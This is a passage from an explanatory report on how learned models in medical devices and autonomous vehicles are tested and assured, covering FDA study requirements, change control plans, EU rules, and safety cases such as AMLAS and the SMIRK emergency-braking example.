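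Data from abroad can also be misleading if patients or medical practice differ from those in the United States, so the FDA may want a higher proportion of U.S. data for an AI device than for a traditional one. A manufacturer can use archived records instead of following new patients, but it has to write down the study plan and acceptance criteria before the study begins.

Medical testers often can't check the right answer directly, as the sign reader's testers can by walking up to a sign. Instead, they compare the model's answers with a reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. When that standard is the opinion of clinicians, the FDA asks how many took part, how qualified they were, what they saw, how much they disagreed and how the manufacturer settled disagreements. The clinicians should not see the device's answers.

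Using several clinicians helps, but by an uncertain amount. If three radiologists each misread 10% of X-rays independently, their majority vote is wrong on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of them. If the same faint collapsed lungs mislead all three, the vote is hardly better than one opinion. The study would then count the model as wrong when it finds a collapsed lung that all three missed.

### Confidence intervals and subgroups

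The main figures for a device that gives a yes-or-no answer are sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it finds, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears. The FDA generally does not accept a bare percentage as the main result. It expects a 95% confidence interval, whose lower end the manufacturer can compare with a limit set beforehand. A common approximation for the interval is

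*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the measured share and *n* the number of patients. Suppose the limit is 85% and the lung software finds 90% of collapsed lungs:

| Sample | Lower end of the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | 84.1% | Fails |
| 300 patients | 86.6% | Passes |
| 300 X-rays, three from each of 100 patients | 84.5% | Fails |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.8 between results for the same patient. Under that assumption, 300 such X-rays are equivalent to about 115 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for repeated pictures of one sign. The FDA warns that ignoring repeated measurements makes the interval too narrow.

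It also expects results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment, because a good overall figure can hide poor results in one group. The groups need to be large enough for a statistical test only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" of patients are enough, which is a weak safeguard. If the software finds 27 of 30 collapsed lungs in patients over 80, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 74% to 97%, which is too wide to establish whether the software is safe for them.

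### Pictures the device refuses to read

Some devices reject poor pictures before the model sees them, which can inflate their scores. The FDA describes two skin-disease apps that use the same model, one of which rejects more pictures. With invented numbers for 1,000 pictures of diseased skin, the comparison might look like this:

| | Rejected | Found | Sensitivity on accepted pictures | Sensitivity if every rejection counts as a miss |
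|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 200 | 760 | 95.0% | 76.0% |
| App B | 20 | 833 | 85.0% | 83.3% |

App A looks better only because it rejects many difficult pictures. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to report how many pictures the device rejects and to repeat the analysis under the worst-case assumption in the last column. The same check would be useful for the sign reader, because its developers could improve its score by making it give no answer more often.

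### Monitoring after release

A frozen model can perform differently when its surroundings change. Suppose the lung software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 100 of every 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. It gives 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones. If the hospital starts using it on all routine X-rays, and only 20 of every 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, it gives 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones. The share of correct alerts falls from 50% to 16%, and radiologists may start to ignore the alerts.

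The draft describes plans for detecting changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour, and for correcting the problems they cause. However, the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device unless the rules for that type of device require it. The FDA can make monitoring a condition of premarket approval, but most AI devices use the 510(k) route instead.

All manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions they learn of. These reports, and the recalls that may follow, reveal obvious failures better than missed diagnoses. A hospital will notice if the lung software crashes. But if the software begins to miss 15% of collapsed lungs instead of 10%, each miss looks like an ordinary error, and nobody may notice the trend unless they compare the alerts with later diagnoses. A lack of recalls therefore doesn't show that a device is accurate, because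 its manufacturer may not be measuring its accuracy.

The Congressional Research Service reports disagreement over whether the FDA has enough power to oversee AI devices. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the changes in law it needs to oversee them. Congress has since required the FDA to report on its authority to monitor these devices after release. Others think the FDA's current powers are adequate and point to their flexibility, such as the option to exempt some moderate-risk devices from premarket notification.

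### Agreeing changes in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to send the FDA a new submission and wait for a decision. This process works better for hardware that rarely changes than for a model its developers expect to retrain. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers of any kind of device to include a predetermined change control plan in a submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without another review.

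The guidance on these plans for AI devices is final. The FDA first issued it in December 2024, and the current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. A plan is optional. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar on the December version, explains its three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
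2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

A plan should list only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. FDA reviewers decide case by case whether a change is suitable. Mondaq's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* notes that the December guidance doesn't explain which changes to a device's approved uses might qualify. For the protocol, it lists data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and says the acceptance criteria should be fixed in advance.

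### A worked example

Suppose the FDA has authorised the lung software for adults, on X-ray machines from two makers. In the original study, its sensitivity and specificity were both 90%. The company's plan lists two changes: retraining on X-rays from more hospitals, and adding machines from a third maker. For every new version, the protocol requires:

- a fresh, sealed test set of 400 patients with a collapsed lung and 400 without, from at least three hospitals that supplied no training data
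- a diagnosis for each patient from three radiologists who have not seen the software's answers
- a 95% confidence interval whose lower end is above 85%, for both sensitivity and specificity
- sensitivity and specificity no more than 2 percentage points below those of the originally authorised version on the same patients

The last limit is there because a modified model could meet the third limit and still be worse than the original. The original might find 92% of the collapsed lungs in a new test set, for example, and a model that found only 89% would still pass. The FDA wants the modified device to stay as safe and effective as the version without the changes. Comparing each version with the original, rather than with the one before it, also prevents a slow decline, such as five versions in a row each losing 2 percentage points.

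The company retrains the model and tests it. The first attempt fails, so the developers adjust the model and test it on a new set:

| | Collapsed lungs found | Lower end | Other patients cleared | Lower end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 366 of 400 (91.5%) | 88.8% | 352 of 400 (88.0%) | 84.8% | Fails |
| Second attempt | 364 of 400 (91.0%) | 88.2% | 360 of 400 (90.0%) | 87.1% | Passes |

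The first version found more collapsed lungs than the authorised model had in its original study, but it raised too many false alarms to pass. If the second version also passes the comparison with the authorised model, the company can release it, record the analysis in its quality system and give users the information the plan requires.

Other situations would take the company outside the plan:

| What the company does | What follows |
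|---|---|
| Releases the first version anyway, because it finds more collapsed lungs | The version missed an acceptance limit, so the plan doesn't cover it |
| Tests the new version at one hospital instead of three | The change is on the list but the method is not, so the plan doesn't cover it |
| Extends the software to children | The change is not on the list |
| Lowers the limit from 85% to 80% | The company is changing the plan itself, which generally needs a new submission |

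In the first three cases the company has to apply the ordinary rules for changes, which usually require a new submission. If it makes a significant change outside the plan, it also has to establish the plan again for the new version.

The FDA requires a competitor that seeks 510(k) clearance by comparison with the lung software to use the version the FDA authorised, not one that the software's maker changed later under its plan. Otherwise, the competitor could claim equivalence to a version that no FDA reviewer had examined.

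### What the plan does to the budget

As the earlier section on discovered requirements showed, each round of retraining can require a full round of testing. With a change control plan, the company still has to do that testing, but it avoids a new submission and can predict the cost because it knows the size of each test before retraining.

If 2% of chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, the company has to search about 400 / 0.02 = 20,000 X-rays to fill one test set. Three radiologists then read 800 X-rays each, which makes 2,400 readings. A company that expects three releases and one failed attempt should budget for four sets:

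4 × 20,000 = 80,000 X-rays to search

4 × 2,400 = 9,600 readings

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence here, as they did for the sign reader. A model whose specificity is exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the specificity part of one test. If four such models are tested, the chance that at least one passes that part is about 10%.

In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to control for multiple comparisons in their validation studies. A good plan would do the same for retraining, by limiting the number of attempts or making each test stricter.

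### What authorisation does and doesn't establish

An FDA authorisation means that the agency accepted the manufacturer's evidence for a stated use. That evidence doesn't always include following patients over time or testing the device at several hospitals. Depending on the device, the FDA accepts laboratory tests, animal studies, archived patient data or clinical trials. A manufacturer can also show that an AI device is equivalent to one that doesn't use AI, if the two have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The total of 1,450 devices is therefore a poor measure of how much clinical evidence supports them, and a hospital choosing a device needs to see the study itself.

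The published summary should help with this. The draft includes an example "model card", a short document for users that lists the device's intended use, measured performance and known limitations. One limitation could be that the training data contained only a few patients with a rare form of the disease.

Generative models, which produce text or images, don't fit this kind of study easily because their output is open-ended, so there is no single sensitivity to measure. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised one. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to evaluate generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based".

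### The European rules

In the European Union, manufacturers must carry out a clinical evaluation under the Medical Device Regulation. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body must also assess the device. AI-based devices that need this assessment count as high-risk under the AI Act, which adds duties on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied those duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so the 2027 date given in older guides may change.

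### How medicine differs from aviation

Although the FDA focuses on clinical results, its draft guidance also asks manufacturers to describe the model's architecture, loss function, training settings and any pre-training data in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent. Reviewers use this information to find likely weaknesses and decide what the tests should cover. The draft has no counterpart to DO-178C's objectives for tracing low-level requirements and for structural coverage, or to EASA's numerical bound on generalisation.

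EASA wants explanations that help people understand a model's outputs. The FDA says these can be useful but warns that badly designed ones can seriously mislead users, and wants manufacturers to test them. The FDA's approach is better because a coloured patch on an X-ray can look convincing even when the model's answer is wrong.

Medicine has good reason to rely more on measured performance than aviation does, because a diagnostic model's errors are often common enough to count. A study of several hundred patients can show that a device finds more than 85% of collapsed lungs, and doctors can compare that with their own results. No study of practical size can show that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours, so aviation has to give more weight to the software's development process. A clinical study also helps validate the device, whereas even perfect traceability records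 would not show that the software helps patients.

The same reasoning counts against relying on clinical studies when errors are rare and severe. Suppose a learned model sets the dose on an insulin pump, and 400 patients use it for a month without a dangerous overdose. By the zero-failure rule, the study shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 patient in 130 would have a dangerous overdose in a month. A rate near that limit would be far too high, and enlarging the study would lower the limit only slowly. For such a device, the manufacturer needs something closer to aviation's methods, such as the separate dose limiter described earlier.

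## How does an assurance case combine the evidence for a learned model?

An assurance case about safety, which engineers usually call a safety case, starts with a claim that a system is safe for a stated use, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Reviewers can see what each test is supposed to show, and engineers who change the model can see which evidence they must replace.

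### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A case for the sign reader might begin with the claim "The sign reader is acceptably safe for informing pilots at three named airports in daylight." The airports, the daylight and the pilots' role are the claim's context, and the claim doesn't apply outside it. Four smaller claims could support it:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A 10% limit on missed pictures keeps missed signs within the safety budget | The calculation that leads from the budget to the limit |
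| The test pictures represent the three airports | Measures of data coverage and a review of the operating conditions |
| The model misses at most 10% of pictures | Results on pictures the developers had not seen |
| The program on the aircraft performs as well as the trained model | Results from both versions on the same pictures |

The argument is the reasoning from the smaller claims to the main one. A reviewer checks it by asking whether the main claim could be false even if all four smaller claims were true. Here it could, because none of the four covers false readings, which might mislead the pilots, so the argument has a gap even if all the evidence is sound.

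Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a product of the development work, such as a test log, together with a verifiable statement of fact. A folder of 5,000 test results becomes evidence only when someone states what it shows, for example that the model missed 7.8% of the pictures.

### How a case differs from a list of objectives

When a committee writes a standard such as DO-178C, its members debate which evidence to require. Rushby points out that they generally publish the list of evidence without the argument behind it. A company can then comply in full without anyone noticing that its system has a danger the committee never considered.

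A company that writes a safety case has to argue that its own system is safe. It can leave out work that adds nothing and add checks that no standard requires, so Rushby thinks a case could give stronger assurance at lower cost. But he warns that a single company's case may lack the collective experience behind an established standard. A company can combine the two approaches by using compliance with a standard as evidence in its case.

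### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Hawkins and colleagues developed the method at the University of York, mainly for supervised models that do not learn in service. It assumes that safety engineers have already identified the system's hazards and written correct safety requirements for the system.

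| Stage | What the team must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that the component has to meet, given the rest of the system and its surroundings |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness, and evidence that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, and checks against the requirements |
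| 4. Model learning | The model, a log of the design decisions, and the developers' own test results |
| 5. Model verification | Results for every safety requirement, and a record of how the team kept the verification data from the developers |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the component in the complete system, and a log of the errors to expect from it |

At each stage the team also writes an argument that links these products to the claims, using a template that AMLAS provides.

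The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail. When tests expose gaps in the data or the requirements, the team goes back to the earlier stages.

### A worked case: false alarms in SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They published the code, data and safety case. SMIRK is meant for a very simple setting: a rural road on a clear day, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

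When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compresses the relevant part of the picture and tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, so SMIRK doesn't brake.

The safety analysis identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something that isn't one. The team judged a missed pedestrian more severe, but the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. The case deals with that hazard as follows:

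| Step | What the case contains |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car brakes hard for an object that is not a pedestrian |
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Component requirements | Reject objects unlike the training data, and give false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres |
| Data | 100 simulated crossings by simple shapes: cylinders for development, spheres and cones for the developers' tests, cubes and pyramids for verification |
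| Verification results | 330 false detections in 158,066 images (0.21%) without the anomaly detector, and 23 (0.015%) with it |

Engineers from a company that had not developed the model led the verification. The pedestrian detector failed the 0.1% limit on false detections by itself but met it with the anomaly detector's help. The anomaly detector rejected every shape, so the 23 remaining false detections were all pedestrians whose bounding boxes were inaccurate, and braking for them would have been right. The braking system, SMIRK, also never braked for a shape in 26 simulated drives.

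The main remaining doubt is whether these results apply to real objects. The simulator contains only what somebody has added, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this severely limits the variety of objects SMIRK has to reject. A pyramid, for example, is a poor substitute for a deer or a rubbish bin. The team also switched off the anomaly detector for objects less than 10 metres away because it couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at that distance.

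### What the averages hide

The 0.1% limit is much weaker than it looks. Only about 700 of the 158,066 verification images came from crossings by shapes, and almost all the others came from pedestrian crossings. Without the anomaly detector, the network mistook a shape for a pedestrian in about 300 of those 700 images, or more than 40%, but the error rate over the whole set was only 0.21%. A component that made this mistake in one out of six shape images would still have met the limit.

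The anomaly detector also made SMIRK miss more pedestrians. It rejected 2,762 images in which the first network had correctly found one, which raised the share of misses within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the 7% limit. But 2,546 of the rejected images showed the same figure, a male construction worker. The anomaly detector probably rejected him because none of the three people in its training data wore similar clothes.

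All the extra misses happened within 50 metres, where the worker appeared in about 29,000 images. SMIRK therefore missed him in roughly 9% of those images, which is over the limit. The consequences could be worse than the 9% miss rate alone would imply, because SMIRK ignores an object for the rest of the encounter once it has rejected it. SMIRK did brake for the worker in all four of the basic simulated drives that included him, but four drives are too few to rule out a failure in one encounter out of ten. Borg and colleagues analysed children separately, but not the worker, and concluded that the component met all its requirements.

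One of the written requirements also does not match its test. It requires that in 99% of five-image sequences, the component miss a pedestrian at most once. The test allowed 3% of sequences to break this rule, so the component passed with 2.3%, even though it failed the written requirement, which allows only 1%.

The case also does not show that the limits themselves are strict enough. Pai calculated his limit for the No Entry sign detector from an aircraft safety target. Borg and colleagues adapted their limits from earlier research and an example in AMLAS, then checked in simulation that they suited SMIRK. These weaknesses are serious, but outsiders can find them only because the team published the requirements and detailed results together.

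### When a requirement turns up late

Reviewers who inspected the first version of SMIRK's requirements added that the component must recognise pedestrians whatever their size and appearance. The results for the construction worker suggest a further requirement: "The component shall miss at most 7% of images of each type of pedestrian within 50 metres."

Suppose the team adds this requirement and retrains only the anomaly detector, using pictures of people in work clothes. The links in the case show what else has to change:

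| Part of the case | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| Hazards and system requirement | Nothing |
| Component requirements | Add the new limit and have it reviewed |
| Data | Add people in work clothes to the development data, and find new people for verification |
| Pedestrian detector | Measure its misses for each type of pedestrian; its earlier results remain valid |
| Anomaly detector | Retrain it and repeat every test that includes it |
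| Complete system | Repeat the simulated drives with pedestrians and with shapes |

The team has to repeat the tests with shapes because an anomaly detector that accepts more kinds of clothing might also accept a pyramid. The claim about ghost braking hasn't changed, but its evidence came from the old detector. An explicit link between the claim and the detector makes this easy to see. The assurance case doesn't reduce the work of repeating the tests, and it shows only the dependences that someone recorded.

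### Overarching Properties

In aviation, a company may also need an argument to explain why it departed from DO-178C. An international working group, with support from NASA and the FAA, developed three "Overarching Properties" that could provide a structure for one. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets them out in detail. Applied to the sign reader, they raise these questions:

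| Property | Meaning | Question for the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want | Do the requirements mention snow on signs? |
| Correctness | The product does what its definition requires in foreseeable conditions | Does it find the signs that the requirements describe? |
| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect | Could it react dangerously to a red truck? |

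These questions help when a company wants to replace a required method. Rushby identifies three purposes that MC/DC can serve: making tests thorough, forcing engineers to write detailed requirements, and exposing code that no requirement explains. These correspond roughly to correctness, intent and innocuity. A company that proposed more test images as a replacement would address only the first purpose.

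Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because engineers can't pick out the weights behind an unwanted reaction and remove them. The company would have to test for harmful reactions and use other parts of the system to limit their effects.

*An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) explains how to build and assess such arguments. *From Skepticism to Understanding* rejects the criticism that the properties are too abstract to be practical. But Holloway's document is not official guidance, so a company that wants to use the properties still has to persuade the authority to accept its argument.

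### Two standards for road vehicles

The car industry has gone further in requiring the argument itself. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case has to address. Companies also have to track measurements in service that could show a claim to be false. The standard doesn't set a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

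ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more broadly, including systems that assist a driver. It calls for an assurance argument that the AI system meets its safety requirements. The developer has to justify its own limits under both documents, so a case can comply with both documents and still contain a limit as weak as SMIRK's 0.1%.

### Why critics distrust safety cases

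Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away signs that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. The example of SMIRK's construction worker supports her concern, since a report concluded that every requirement had been met even though its own figures revealed the problem.

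The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Rushby reports that an independent review found its safety case worthless. According to that review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The Nimrod case shows that people can produce a long, official-looking safety case without finding a fatal hazard.

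There is also little evidence that writing safety cases makes systems safer, just as there is little for software standards.

Nobody has an agreed way to add up the confidence in a case's separate claims. Suppose a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 60%

If an argument rests on ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the doubts are related. It could be as high as 95% if a single doubt, such as whether the simulator is realistic, affects all ten claims, and it is 50% if at most one claim can be false at a time. Graydon and Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that they can give implausible results.

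### How defenders reply

Independent review is the usual remedy for bias, but the reviewer has to do more than sign the document. Haddon-Cave criticised the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case for approving it without proper scrutiny. A useful reviewer for SMIRK would have recalculated the results for each pedestrian and asked for tests with realistic animals.

Teams can also write objections, which safety engineers call "defeaters", into the case. One for SMIRK would be that the shapes are too unlike real objects for the results to apply. The team would have to answer it with evidence, restrict the claim, or state that the doubt remains. This partly answers Leveson, because it makes looking for reasons the system might be unsafe part of the job.

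Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, builds on this idea. They want each step of the argument to be logically complete as far as possible, and they want the team to search for defeaters until no remaining doubt could change the decision. They also want evidence that favours a claim over its opposite. One way to measure this is

P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

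For SMIRK, a good component might mistake 1% of objects for pedestrians, and a bad one 10%. If the 40 verification runs with cubes and pyramids are independent and representative, the good component would complete all 40 without a mistake 67% of the time, and the bad one only 1.5% of the time. That result is useful evidence because it is about 45 times as likely with the good component. But both components would almost certainly meet the limit of 0.1% false detections per image, so meeting it is almost no evidence of which one the team has.

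Assurance 2.0 doesn't settle how to add up confidence, and it relies on judgement for the final decision. It gives reviewers better questions to ask than whether a document exists, but no study has yet shown that these improvements lead to fewer accidents.

### Keeping a case current

A safety case describes one version of a system. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and a retrained model also needs new verification results.

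*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from 2026, proposes specifying what each learned component assumes about its surroundings and what conditions its outputs should meet. Engineers would give these specifications version numbers and update them as the model, training data, operating conditions and evidence from service change. SMIRK's specification could list daylight and a single pedestrian as assumptions. If an assumption failed, the component would report that its output was unreliable.

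A safety case could also borrow from the FDA's change control plans and include a claim that any future version is acceptable if it passes certain tests on new data. The company would then have to defend those tests once, before it knew which versions would pass.

Software can flag a test result that belongs to an old version of the model, but people still have to check whether the argument makes sense. If the team extended SMIRK to night driving without changing the model, every result would still carry the right version number, even though all the test pictures would show daylight.
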